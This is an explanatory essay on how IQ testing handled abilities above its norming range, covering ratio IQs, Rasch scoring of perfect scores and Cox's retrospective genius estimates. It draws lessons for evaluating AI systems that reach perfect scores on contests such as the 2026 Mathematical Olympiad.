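# Certifying Ability Beyond the Human Range: What IQ Testing's Extremes Teach AI Evaluation

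## What does a test need before it can report a level above people?

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures abilities with tests. A test by itself yields only a count of correct answers. To turn that count into a level of ability, the tester has to compare it with something, and for most of the past century that was other people's scores. An IQ of 130, for instance, means that the test-taker scored higher than about 98 percent of people of the same age. Psychometricians call the comparison group the reference population, and they call converting raw scores into positions within it norming.

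Testers run out of people to compare a test-taker with at the top of the range. They first had this problem with very gifted children, and later with adults who hoped to show that they were one in a million. Evaluators of AI systems now have it too, and there may be nobody at the level they want to measure.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for students under 20, is a recent case. Contestants write full proofs for six problems, worth 42 points in all. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote, became the first AI system to score all 42. The best systems had scored 35 the year before. Huawei's system also got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, and so did four models from OpenAI, Anthropic,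 Axiom Math and Moonshot AI when the investor Deedy Das gave them the same problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. Because systems from six developers share the top mark, their scores can't show which is the most able, or how much harder the problems would have to be before one of them failed.

### Two ways of reading a score

Suppose a school draws a spelling test from a list of 250 hard words, and a pupil spells 90 percent of the test words correctly. Popham uses this example in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014) to separate two interpretations of one result. The teacher can conclude that the pupil has mastered about 90 percent of the list. This interpretation is criterion-referenced because it describes which tasks the test-taker can do, regardless of who else can do them. The teacher can also make a norm-referenced interpretation by comparing the pupil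 with others, which could place the same result at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the others spelled. Popham insists that the two terms describe interpretations and not tests, so a single answer sheet can support both.

The distinction came out of a ceiling problem. A test's ceiling is the level above which it cannot tell test-takers apart. During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber crews by ranking each trainee against earlier ones, which worked well because their scores were spread out. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which pupils work through small steps and writers keep revising the material until almost everyone learns it. Almost every pupil then got almost everything right, so ranking them by score became pointless. In 1963 Glaser proposed comparing scores with a described body of skill instead.

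AI evaluators are in roughly Glaser's position, and a criterion-referenced score would also free them from needing a reference population. But Glaser's colleagues could describe the whole skill and mark every answer because they already had the skill. Evaluators who want to describe and mark tasks beyond the best human performance don't have the skill they are testing.

### From rarity to a number

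Modern IQ scores are norm-referenced throughout. Older tests divided a child's mental age by actual age; today's use the deviation IQ, which starts from rank. The tester finds what fraction of the test-taker's age group scores as high or higher, looks up how many standard deviations above the mean a normal curve puts that fraction, and converts:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (standard deviations above the mean)

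On a normal curve, one person in 44 has an IQ of 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above the mean. One in 741 has an IQ of 145 or higher, at least three standard deviations above. One in a million corresponds to about 4.75 standard deviations, or an IQ of about 171. On tests that use a standard deviation of 16 instead of 15, the same ability gives an IQ of about 176.

IQ points measure rarity, so the step from 130 to 145 may not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 145 to 160. The arithmetic also gives a score for any rarity, including rarities that no sample contains. The publisher Pearson normed the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children on 2,200 children, and one in 2,200 corresponds to an IQ of about 150. But the test compares children with others of their own age, and the sample covers ages 6 to 16, so there are only about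 200 children for each year of age. One in 200 corresponds to an IQ of about 139, and any score above that depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Pearson nevertheless extended the scale at the request of the National Association for Gifted Children. In *Extended Norms*, Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) raised the maximum for the test's overall scores to 210. They note that only 16 children in the norming sample had reached 150 on any of these scores, and that the bell curve predicts one child in 20 million at 180 or above. The same curve puts 210 at one in about nine trillion, which is more than a thousand times the number of people alive.

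Some evidence supports part of the extended scale. In a separate group of 108 highly gifted children, about 43 percent got a higher full-scale IQ under the new norms, so children whom the old scale had bunched together did differ in their raw scores. The highest full-scale IQ in the group rose from 156 to 162. Full-scale scores between 162 and 210 are extrapolated beyond the data.

Raiford and colleagues also found that the extension helps younger children most, because at older ages many parts of the test have little room left above the old maximum. A gifted six-year-old can go on to questions that challenge a sixteen-year-old, but there is no similar supply of harder questions for a gifted sixteen-year-old or for an AI system that has surpassed the best adults.

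### Why a perfect score has no level

A tester can try to get away from rank by modelling the questions as well as the people. Item response theory is a family of models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

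Ability and difficulty share one scale, measured in logits. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises to 73 percent when ability is one logit above difficulty and 95 percent when it is three logits above, but it never reaches 100 percent.

On a test of five questions with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the best ability estimate for someone who gets four right is about 1.9, because that is the ability at which the model predicts four correct answers on average. Someone who gets all five right has no finite best estimate. The chance of answering each question correctly keeps rising with ability but never reaches 1, so the model doesn't predict an average of five at any ability.

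| Ability (logits) | Chance of all five right | Standard error of an estimate here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 82% | 2.4 |
| 6 | 97% | 6.0 |

The last column gives the typical size of the error in an estimate at that level. It is one over the square root of the sum of P × (1 − P) across the questions. A question adds most to that sum when the test-taker has an even chance of answering it correctly, and almost nothing when success is nearly certain. At an ability of 6, success is nearly certain on all five questions, so the error is larger than the whole span of the test.

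Testing programs still have to report a value for a perfect score. Linacre, in *Extreme scores*, a manual page for the Rasch software Winsteps, explains that the program leaves out perfect scorers while it estimates everyone else, then assigns them an imputed value. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight ways to choose that value. A common choice is to subtract half a point from the perfect score; others subtract a third or a quarter of a point. In the five-question example, the same answers give an ability of 2.9 when half a point is subtracted and 3.7 when a quarter is subtracted.

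Wright regards most of the difference between the methods as hair-splitting, which seems fair when the aim is to keep a class average computable. His rule of thumb is that the imputed value should lie at least one logit above the neighbouring score, and that going beyond 1.2 logits requires "convincing justification". But all eight methods assume that people are given tests reasonably matched to their ability, so a perfect scorer's ability is probably only a little above the level of the hardest question. That assumption is in doubt when an AI system sits a contest written for teenagers.

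The model also needs a reference population. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper that urges AI evaluators to adopt these methods, explains that the question difficulties come from the responses of a group of test-takers, and that the ability scale takes its meaning from that group. On a standard scale, an ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the group used to calibrate the questions.

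### Ranking, lower bound, upper bound

"Above human level" can mean several things, and a certificate would have to specify which. The claim might be that system A is more able than system B, that a system can do at least a certain amount (a lower bound), or that it can do no more than a certain amount (an upper bound).

To rank systems A and B, an evaluator needs tasks on which they get different results. If both have perfect scores, as at the Olympiad, the evaluator can't rank them. The ranking doesn't require human performance data; chess engines get their ratings from games against each other. But a ranking alone doesn't show how high either system's ability is.

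A test's ceiling does much less harm to a lower bound on ability than to an exact estimate. A lower bound requires verified success on tasks whose difficulty has been established separately. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 5 write four independent solutions to each of the six 2026 Olympiad problems. A panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct, and human experts gave full marks to the six solutions they graded, one per problem. The cutoff for a gold medal was 29 points. If the 24 attempts were independent, the result would rule out a success rate below about 88 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. They are not quite independent, because they cover only six problems, but luck is still a poor explanation for the result. Anthropic can reasonably state that the model solves problems of this kind reliably, and a harder contest could only raise the lower bound.

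A test can put an upper bound on a system's ability only if the system gets some questions wrong. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly answers a question of difficulty 0.6 but misses one of difficulty 0.8, so its ability probably lies between the two. The correct answer sets the lower bound and the wrong answer sets the upper one, so a perfect score gives no upper bound.

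Even a real failure counts against a system's ability only if the evaluator drew out the system's best performance, a task called elicitation. For one of its 24 solutions, Claude Opus 5 used up its output limit on the first try. Anthropic ran it again at a lower effort setting and got a correct proof. An evaluator who stopped after the first try would have recorded a failure on a problem the model could solve.

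### The ceiling in the answer key

If an examiner can tell right answers from wrong ones, harder questions will fix a test whose ceiling is too low, at least for a while. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that in many fields examiners lose this ability at about the point where AI systems overtake people, because experts wrote the answer key. In 1970, an examiner could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, until the programs began to find winning moves that grandmasters thought were mistakes.

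In his main example, radiologists label 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer and get 900 right. If their labels serve as the answer key, a system that reads every scan correctly will score 90 percent, while one that reproduces all their labels, including the errors, will score 100 percent. An examiner with only this key would prefer the second system. If the first system had improved gradually, its score would have started to fall as it passed the experts.

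Item response theory offers a partial check on the answer key. Able test-takers do better than weak ones on a sound question, and where they do worse, the key may be wrong. Zhuang and colleagues describe a study in which researchers inspected sixty questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and found that this statistic could identify errors in the answers. But the method uses the same key to estimate ability, so it can catch a few bad answers only when most of the others are good. If the experts are wrong about most of the hard cases, the best systems will look weak on those cases, and the statistics will seem to confirm the experts' answers.

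How much this matters depends on whether there is another source of truth. Mathematicians can check proofs they could not have found, so Manheim expects people to notice when AI systems surpass them in mathematics. Accident counts show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers without relying on expert judgment of the driving, but they only cover driving within the speed limit, so they don't show how safe the cars would be at twice the speed. For the scans, later results provide a better check. Some patients whom the system flagged and the radiologists cleared will have a visible tumour a year later, so a hospital could correct the score by going back to look, though Manheim doubts that many would.

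Treatment recommendations are harder to score, because doctors will refuse to give a drug they believe would harm the patient, even if a system recommends it. If the system was right, there will be no record of a patient recovering on the drug that could be used to correct the answer key.

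## Why did some children's IQ scores reach 180, 200 and beyond?

From 1916, American psychologists gave a handful of children IQs above 180, and by the 1930s scores above 200 had been reported. Such scores are still quoted. BBC Science Focus' *This is the highest IQ recorded in the world in 2026* puts the columnist Marilyn vos Savant, with a childhood IQ of 228, roughly level with the mathematician Terence Tao, whose estimated IQ of 220 to 230 is extrapolated from childhood tests. On a modern deviation scale, only one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of even 200. The old scores could go so high because testers calculated them differently, without using rarity.

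### Dividing one age by another

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916. It was an American revision of a French scale by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, and it grouped its questions by age. To place a question, testers gave it to children of different ages and looked for the age at which about half of them passed, as Ruf (2003) explains in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, a bulletin for users of the test's fifth edition. A child who passed everything up to the eight-year level, half of the nine-year questions and nothing harder had a mental age of eight and a half. The ratio IQ compares that with the child's actual age:

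ratio IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

Ruf's later essay *More About IQ Scores* gives the example of a six-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old and so scores 167. A teacher can use that score to choose lessons. But the formula doesn't account for how many six-year-olds do that well, so a score of 167 need not be equally rare at six and at twelve.

Mental growth slows with age, which is one reason to expect a difference. Besides an IQ, the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet gives a score based on the Rasch model, with the average ten-year-old at 500. Ruf lists the age at which the average child reaches each score, so we can calculate the ratio IQ that a fixed lead of ten points on this scale produces.

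| Child's age | Average score at that age | Age at which the average is ten points higher | Ratio IQ of a child ten points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 470 | 6 years 1 month | 122 |
| 6 years 1 month | 480 | 7 years 8 months | 126 |
| 7 years 8 months | 490 | 10 years | 130 |
| 10 years | 500 | 16 years 2 months | 162 |

The lead is ten points in every row. It gives a much higher ratio IQ at age ten because average performance rises so slowly after that age that a ten-point lead equals six years of mental age.

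The spread of ratio IQs varied with age. When Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill revised the test in 1937, they found that the standard deviation ranged from about 12 points at some ages to about 20 at age twelve. A ratio IQ of 160 is five standard deviations above the mean if the standard deviation is 12, but only three if it is 20. On a normal curve, one child in 3.5 million would score that high in the first case and one in 741 in the second. Terman and Merrill printed a table for converting ratios into standard scores, but kept the ratio as the main score because they thought most teachers and doctors had not learned to think in statistical terms.

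Mental age loses its clear meaning in adulthood. Terman and Merrill found that average scores stopped rising in the mid-teens, so no age group's average could define a mental age of 22. They extended the scale anyway by giving several months of credit for each of the hardest questions, and wrote that mental ages above fifteen were "entirely artificial". They divided every adult's mental age by 15, whatever the adult's real age.

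### Marilyn vos Savant's 228

Vos Savant took the 1937 test at about the age of ten. A photo caption in a psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that she answered every question correctly, for a mental age of 22 years 11 months and an IQ of 228. Other accounts give 22 years 10 months, which is probably right, because it was the highest mental age on the scale. A child who passed everything up to the fourteen-year level had 14 years of credit, and the adult questions added up to another 8 years 10 months. That makes 274 months in all, and dividing by 120 months gives 228. (She was born in August 1946 and has dated the test to September 1956. If that is right she was 121 months old, and the ratio was 226.)

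Once she had every question right, her score depended only on her age. The same answers would have given her an IQ of 285 at age eight, 190 at age twelve and 152 as an adult. The test couldn't show how much more she might have been able to do, and the tables in its manual did not go above 170.

Time's *Education* (1937) reported that Terman took little stock in the "fabulous" IQs people kept sending him. The supposed record was then 230, for a nine-year-old boy in Brooklyn. Guinness listed vos Savant's 228 in the 1980s and later dropped its highest-IQ category.

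### Child E

*Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet* (Hollingworth, 1942) describes a more careful case. In November 1916 Leta Hollingworth was teaching a course on mentally deficient children at Columbia University's Teachers College and wanted her students to see one bright child for contrast. Two teachers at a nearby school nominated a boy she calls E. Testing him took two class periods, and he reached the top of the scale, so the test did not fully measure his ability. He was exactly 100 months old (8 years 4 months), so his IQ of "at least 187" means a mental age of at least 187 months, or 15 years 7 months.

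Hollingworth wanted to know how rare this was. She measured the spread of IQs by the probable error, the distance from the mean that contains half of all cases. On a normal curve the probable error is 0.6745 standard deviations. Terman's sample of 905 children in 1916 had given a probable error of 8 IQ points, while the larger and better sample of 1937 gave about 11, according to a note by the book's editor. The choice between the two makes an enormous difference:

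| | 1916 sample | 1937 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Probable error | 8 points | 11 points |
| Standard deviation (probable error / 0.6745) | 11.9 points | 16.3 points |
| Distance of 187 from the mean | 87 / 11.9 = 7.3 standard deviations | 87 / 16.3 = 5.3 standard deviations |
| Rarity of 187 or more | one in 9 trillion | one in 21 million |
| Rarity of 180 or more | one in 130 billion | one in 2.1 million |

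Increasing the estimated spread by three points makes a score like E's about 400,000 times more common. Hollingworth used the 1916 figure and placed E eleven probable errors above the mean, yet she called him "one in a million". That number doesn't follow from her own measurement. She seems to have taken it from the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose top class of ability, Class X, had no upper limit.

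The way she found E also counts against the larger numbers. She asked a room of teachers for one very intelligent pupil, and E was the child she got. That could hardly have happened if only one child in 9 trillion scored so high, and it would have been extremely lucky even at one in 21 million.

Over the next 23 years Hollingworth found eleven more children in and around New York with IQs of 180 or above. Under a normal curve, even with the 1937 spread, it would take about 26 million children to yield twelve with such scores. New York City had about seven million inhabitants of all ages in 1930, and her search was far from complete. She notes that the city attracted able families, which would account for part of the excess. The simplest explanation for the rest is that ratio IQs have a thicker upper tail than the normal curve, so using that curve to calculate rarity makes the children seem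 much rarer than they were.

### From 145 to somewhere between 122 and 133

The third edition of the Stanford-Binet, Form L-M, came out in 1960 and tried to fix the differences between ages. It started from the ratio IQ and adjusted it:

modified ratio IQ = (ratio IQ − mean) × K + 100

The mean is the average ratio IQ at the child's age, and K is a number close to 1 that keeps the standard deviation near 16. If the mean at some age is 102 and K is 0.9, a ratio IQ of 180 becomes (180 − 102) × 0.9 + 100, or about 170.

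This makes a score at six more comparable with one at twelve. But subtracting and multiplying don't change the shape of a distribution, so if too many children have very high ratio IQs, too many will have very high modified ones. Deviation IQs fit the normal curve by construction. Terman and Merrill treated the modified scores as if they fitted it too, with 116 at the 84th percentile. Examiners who used Form L-M with gifted children found far more high scores than the normal curve predicts.

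The publisher of the fifth edition estimated how its scores correspond to those on Form L-M, and Ruf reprints the results:

| Form L-M | Fifth edition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63–74 | 8 to 19 higher |
| 70 | 75–82 | 5 to 12 higher |
| 85 | 86–91 | 1 to 6 higher |
| 100 | 96–100 | 0 to 4 lower |
| 115 | 105–110 | 5 to 10 lower |
| 130 | 114–121 | 9 to 16 lower |
| 145 | 122–133 | 12 to 23 lower |

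In the table, scores move towards the middle from both ends. A child with 145 on Form L-M gets a lower score on the fifth edition, while a child with 55 gets a higher one. Ruf attributes this to the type of score, since fitting ranks to a normal curve pulls in the long tails of the ratio scale. Regression to the mean is another likely contributor, because children who stand out on one test tend to be less extreme on the next, whichever test comes first. Outdated norms could also contribute to the drop from 145. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about 0.3 points a year for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so a child who takes an old test is compared with the weaker scores of an earlier generation. But this raises everyone's score on the old test, so it can't explain why the child with 55 scores higher on the new one.

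Silverman and Kearney, two specialists who wanted to keep the old test in use, provide better evidence for separating the causes. Their paper *Don't Throw Away the Old Binet* reports that gifted children averaged 5 to 6 points lower on the 1991 Wechsler test for children than on its 1974 predecessor. Both tests use deviation IQs, and 17 years at 0.3 points a year comes to about 5 points, so ageing norms are enough to explain the drop. The switch from Form L-M, with norms from 1972, to the fourth edition of the Stanford-Binet in 1986 lowered gifted children's scores much more. In Silverman's 1989 conference paper, *Lost*, 82 gifted children averaged 135.3 on the old test and 121.8 on the new one. Fourteen years of ageing would explain about 4 of those 13.5 points. The other 9 or so must come from the change in the type of score, regression to the mean and differences in content.

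Test content probably matters a good deal. Silverman and Kearney point out that a child could score above 150 on Form L-M with one or two outstanding strengths, such as vocabulary or verbal reasoning. The newer tests average scores over more kinds of task, so a child has to be exceptional at nearly all of them to score as high.

### Did the old scores separate children better?

Linda Silverman, who ran a centre for gifted children in Denver, drew the opposite conclusion from the surplus of high scores. In ten years her centre had tested more than 115 children with IQs above 168 on Form L-M. The normal curve predicts fewer than six at that level among all the schoolchildren of Colorado. Terman had noticed a similar surplus in 1925 and thought that either the IQ technique was imperfect or intelligence does not follow the normal curve. Silverman favours the second explanation and argues that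 when publishers force scores onto the curve, they squeeze very different children into a narrow band.

Her main example is a five-year-old with a mental age of eight. That performance gave an IQ of 165 on the 1960 norms and 153 on the 1972 norms, and she estimates that it would have given one below 140 in 1986. She calculates that an average child lost only about 8 points over the same 26 years. But her average child is eight and her gifted one is five, so part of the gap may exist only because five-year-olds had improved more than eight-year-olds. She also gets the 1986 figure by subtracting the 13.5-point difference between two separate tests, and most of that difference has little to do with new norms.

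Silverman and Kearney describe one child who scored 143 on a newer test and 194 on Form L-M, and another who scored 127 and 182. A third scored 137 on a Wechsler test and, a year later at age nine, missed only two questions on Form L-M and scored "229+". Like vos Savant's score, that one came from dividing the mental age for a nearly perfect test by a child's much lower actual age. Silverman and Kearney chose all three cases because the gap between the tests was large, so the cases can't show how large it usually is.

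Still, the specialists are right that newer tests measure the highest abilities poorly. An author of the fourth edition told Silverman that she had worked on some questions that only children in gifted classes could solve, and that they did not belong in the test because they were useful for too few people. The publisher also had too few highly gifted children in its sample to calculate norms above 148, so it extrapolated the higher ones. Such a test will give very able children similar scores, but Form L-M could have separated them only if its higher scores reflected real differences in what they could do.

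Ruf lists 23 children and young adults whom others had already identified as gifted, 19 of whom had scores on both tests. These 19 averaged 154 on Form L-M and 128 on the fifth edition, with a correlation of only about 0.48. Five of them had scored between 176 and 181 on Form L-M. Their scores on the fifth edition ranged from 123 to 142, though all five should have been near the top if Form L-M had picked out an exceptional group. Three others who had all scored 138 on Form L-M got 117, 128 and 142 on the fifth edition.

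Two of the five had taken Form L-M at about six, and their mothers had doubted the results from the start. Both boys later scored much lower on school achievement tests than an IQ of 180 would suggest. On the fifth edition they scored 131 and 126, which their mothers found more believable. The group is small, and including only gifted people lowers the correlation, so the old scores may have been more informative than these figures suggest. Even so, the old scores are weak evidence that a child with 180 was more able than one with 150.

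A wide range of scores can also give a false impression of precision. Ruf describes two boys of five and a half, Joseph and Albert, who have IQs of 145 and 132 on the fifth edition. Joseph's overall performance matches that of an average child of 9 years 2 months, and Albert's that of one of 7 years 8 months, so their ratio IQs would be 167 and 139. The gap between them grows from 13 points to 28, although their performance is the same. Ruf also thinks Form L-M had a high range of available scores but not necessarily a high ceiling, because a very gifted child of ten could run out of questions.

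### The Extended IQ

The fifth edition nevertheless allows very high scores. Its ordinary scale ends at 160, but an optional Extended IQ runs from 161 to 225. These are meant as deviation scores, so 225 would be more than eight standard deviations above the mean. Ruf calls the Extended IQ experimental and tells examiners not to expect anyone to score above 160.

The extended score seems to have almost no data behind it. The norming sample included a few people who had scored above 200 on Form L-M, and none of them got more than 148 on the norming version of the fifth edition. In Ruf's group of 23, the person with 203 on Form L-M got 144, and the highest score was 146. Tyler, a 17-year-old in one of her case studies, reached the maximum on six of the ten subtests, but his IQ was also 146, below the 150 at which an examiner can consider calculating an extended score.

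Ruf's estimate that about 933 people in the United States have IQs above 160 looks like a slip. The normal curve puts about one person in 31,600 at that level, or roughly 9,000 in a country of 290 million. More than a hundred of them would be in each school year, so specialists in giftedness should have met some. But Ruf, who helped collect the gifted sample for the norms and then gave the test for over 12 years, writes that to her knowledge most assessors have never scored anyone above 160 on it. The test may have too few hard questions, or the normal curve may be wrong this far out. Either way, nobody has checked the values between 161 and 225 against people with IQs in that range.

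### Borrowing an older reference population

A tester who wants to tell apart two children who both reach a test's ceiling needs harder questions, and tests for older students already have them. Giving such a test to a younger child is called above-level testing. Hollingworth in effect did this in 1916, when an eight-year-old reached the top of a scale that included questions for adults.

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, made the practice common. He founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971 and began talent searches that, Silverman wrote in 1989, had involved over a million young people. Pupils in the seventh and eighth grades, most of them 12 to 14 years old, qualified by scoring above the 95th percentile on an achievement test for their own grade. They then took the SAT, a college admission test for students about to leave high school. Pupils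 who had similar scores on the easier test scored anywhere from 200 to 800 on the SAT, the full range of the scale.

This is better evidence of real differences than the wide spread on Form L-M, because it comes from new answers to harder questions. Most of these pupils get some questions wrong, so their scores have an upper bound.

The method compares a child with older students. A twelve-year-old girl who scores 600 in SAT mathematics has done as well as a seventeen-year-old with the same score, and her teachers can plan with that in mind. Testers would need results from twelve-year-olds in general to work out how rare her score is for her age, but the talent searches tested only those who qualified and chose to take part. A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one, because a child may miss an algebra question if nobody has taught her algebra. Silverman regards the SAT as a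 measure of achievement as much as of intelligence.

Above-level testing depends on finding an older group that does better. Seventeen-year-olds can serve as the comparison for a twelve-year-old girl, and university students for a gifted seventeen-year-old. After that, age is of little use. Testers have to look for people with more training or talent, such as professional mathematicians, but there is no higher group to compare the best of them with.

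The age comparisons in the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet stop somewhere between 20 and 55 years, depending on the scale, and Tyler had exceeded them on every scale before he left high school. For people like him, Ruf recommends the scores based on the Rasch model, which an examiner can interpret by looking at the tasks people complete at each level, such as defining a difficult word. But those scores also depend on questions that somebody in the norming sample could answer.

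## Can ability be estimated from achievements after the fact?

In the 1920s Catharine Cox, a doctoral student of Terman's at Stanford, estimated IQs for people who had died before IQ tests existed. Terman was following more than 1,500 high-scoring children to see how many would become eminent. *The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (Cox, 1926) instead starts with eminent adults and estimates how they would have scored when young. Her figures still circulate in lists of the highest IQs in history, usually with Goethe at the top, at 200 or 210.

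Cox took her names from a list by the psychologist James McKeen Cattell, who had ranked the 1,000 most eminent people in history by the space they took up in biographical dictionaries. She worked down from the top, leaving out people born before 1450 and people who owed their fame to noble birth, and ended up with 301. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who has studied her data since the 1970s, counts 192 creators and 109 leaders among them in Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* (2018), an excerpt from one of his books. Napoleon ranked first in eminence and the English writer Harriet Martineau last.

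Cox then searched records in English, French and German for anything about her subjects' early lives. According to the blog post *Did Goethe have an IQ of 200?* (2020), the search produced 6,000 pages of notes, which she condensed into short biographies.

### From a childhood letter to an IQ

Terman had tried the method on Galton in 1917. His evidence included a letter in which the young Galton told his sister that he was four and could read any English book, recite 52 lines of Latin poetry, do any addition and multiply by most of the numbers up to 11. On the Stanford-Binet, the tasks for age four included naming a key, a knife and a penny, and repeating three digits. Copying a written sentence was a task for age seven, and writing from dictation was for age eight. From the feats in the letter and others, Terman judged that Galton's mental age had been almost twice his actual age, which gives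 a ratio IQ of nearly 200.

When a child is that young, the estimated IQ depends heavily on the exact age by which mental age is divided. Galton dated the letter 15 February 1827, the day before his fifth birthday. A mental age of eight gives an IQ of 200 for a child who has just turned four, but 160 for one about to turn five.

Cox wanted two such estimates for each person, one for the years up to 17 and one for 17 to 26. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who attacked the study in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), describes how she got them. Five people, including Terman, read the biographies and scored each period. They started from a base of about 100, which varied with the father's occupation, and added points for signs of precocity. Cox graded occupations in five steps worth ten points each, so a child from the top class could get 120 without having done anything notable.

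Three of the five raters gave similar averages. Of the other two, one scored people much higher and one much lower. Cox dropped them both, arguing that they would have cancelled out. That may be true of the group average, but not necessarily of any one person's IQ. In a separate set of ratings, of character traits, the correlation between two raters ranged from 0.13 to 0.83 across traits and averaged 0.53.

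Closer agreement among the raters would also have been weak evidence that their estimates were accurate, because they all read the same summaries and would have missed whatever the biographers had missed.

### Thin records and low scores

The three remaining raters gave averages of about 135 for youth and 145 for early adulthood. Cox thought the true figures were well above these. If a rater starts at 100 and adds points only for recorded achievements, a person with few records stays near 100, however able. She therefore adjusted the scores to allow for poor records, which raised the averages to about 155 and 165.

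Some individuals' scores moved much further. Copernicus and Cervantes both got 105 for their youth, about which almost nothing is known. Their corrected scores for early adulthood are 160 and 155. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son, also got 105 for his youth, based on his having been a reliable errand boy who asked questions. He got 150 for early adulthood even before the correction.

Such a correction depends heavily on a guess about how much evidence has survived. In a simple version, suppose a rater gives someone 130, and we think the record preserves half of the evidence that would have raised the score above 100. Doubling the 30 points gives 160. If we think only 40 percent survives, the answer is 175. Nobody knows the share for a fifteenth-century childhood. The bottom grade on Cox's own seven-step reliability scale meant a guess based on no data.

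Gould's main objection is that the scores measure the biographical record rather than the person's ability. His best evidence is Cox's correlation of 0.77 between the IQs for early adulthood and her index of how reliable the information was. Squaring that figure shows that the two share about 59 percent of their variation.

The correlation doesn't prove his case by itself. A brilliant child may attract more attention from parents and tutors, so that ability produces the records instead of the records producing the score. Cox leaned on this argument when she treated a blank childhood as a sign of an ordinary one. But it works badly for poor families, who had no tutors to write things down, and Faraday's 45-point rise is hard to explain as a change in Faraday. The group's ten-point rise between the two periods points the same way, since there is usually more to read about a person's twenties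 than about their childhood. (It could also come from the raters giving credit for the first famous works. That would be a different fault in the estimates, but still a fault.)

The raters must have weighed what they read to some extent, so the objection goes too far if it claims that they only counted entries. They gave John Stuart Mill, whose father taught him Greek at three, an estimated IQ of 190 for his youth and 170 for early adulthood, even though his adult record was no thinner.

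Gould also describes the correction as a pull towards the group averages of 135 and 145, which can't be quite right, because that would have lowered Goethe's score, which rose from 200 to 210, and left the group average roughly unchanged. But he is right about how much the correction changes the order. Before it, the fifty most eminent people averaged 142 and the fifty least eminent 133. Afterwards, they averaged 160 and 165. Since adjusting for missing records reversed the comparison, we can't use it to tell which group was more able.

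### Did the more eminent have higher IQs?

Cox reported a correlation of 0.25 between eminence and IQ in early adulthood, but the quality of the records could account for all of it. If IQ estimates correlate at 0.77 with record quality, then eminence need only correlate with record quality at 0.32 to produce this result, since 0.77 × 0.32 is about 0.25. That seems plausible, because Cattell measured eminence by the length of biographical entries, and people with long entries probably tend to have well-documented childhoods.

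Simonton tested this in 1976 with an analysis that accounted for several influences at once. He writes in *Select Publication Abstracts* that the link Cox found was an artefact, partly of the reliability of the data but mostly of a bias in how the sample was spread over time. If both the IQ estimates and the eminence ranks change with date of birth, the two will correlate across the whole sample even if they are unrelated among people of the same period.

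Simonton later took a more favourable view. *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain* (Simonton and Song, 2009) reanalysed data on 282 of Cox's subjects, adding unpublished ratings of their early health that Cox had gathered for a second study in 1936. This time, higher IQ was associated with greater eminence, as well as with better mental health and worse physical health. In the Nautilus excerpt, Simonton writes that the link between IQ and eminence remains after correcting for reliability and that others have replicated it, though he calls it only moderate. For example, Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian historian, has an estimated IQ of 195 but ranks 242nd in eminence, while Napoleon's highest estimate is 145.

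The 1976 result is hard to reconcile with the later one from the summaries alone. The analyses controlled for different variables, and a correlation this small may well appear or disappear depending on the controls.

The finding about physical health is odd, because in ordinary populations people with higher IQs tend to be healthier. Passages from the paper quoted in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health* (2009) offer two explanations. The path to extraordinary achievement may differ from normal development, or the selection of the sample may have distorted the correlations. Their example of the second is that, among students admitted to graduate school in psychology, college grades can correlate negatively with admission test scores, presumably because applicants with poor grades got in only if their test scores were high. The mix of occupations may also have contributed, since military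 commanders had unusually good health and low estimated IQs, while philosophers and imaginative writers had high estimated IQs.

Selection also limits what the small correlation between IQ and eminence can tell us. Everyone in Cox's sample was famous, and a factor that matters a lot in the general population can look weak within such a narrow range. However, studies that use real intelligence tests also find a weak link. The meta-analysis *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* reports average correlations of 0.14 to 0.20, depending on how the researchers measured achievement.

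### Eight presidents become forty-two

Simonton defends the estimates by arguing that they agree with measures obtained in other ways. *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance* (Simonton, 2018) praises Cox for using independent raters and for publishing four figures per person, two raw and two corrected. It describes her IQs as a gauge of precocity, a more modest claim than calling them a measure of intelligence.

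The comparison sets Cox's estimates for American presidents against two other measures. For the first, researchers took character descriptions from biographies and removed everything that identified the president, and a separate team then rated the extracts. For the second, biographers filled in personality questionnaires about the presidents they had studied. Both measures correlate with Cox's estimates at between 0.70 and 0.92.

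These figures are high, but only eight presidents appear in Cox's sample. With eight cases, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. The methods also all rely on material from biographers. A rater who knows that the subject became president may read greatness back into his youth, and removing the names from the extracts does address this serious problem. Cox's raters, by contrast, knew that they were reading about Goethe or Lincoln.

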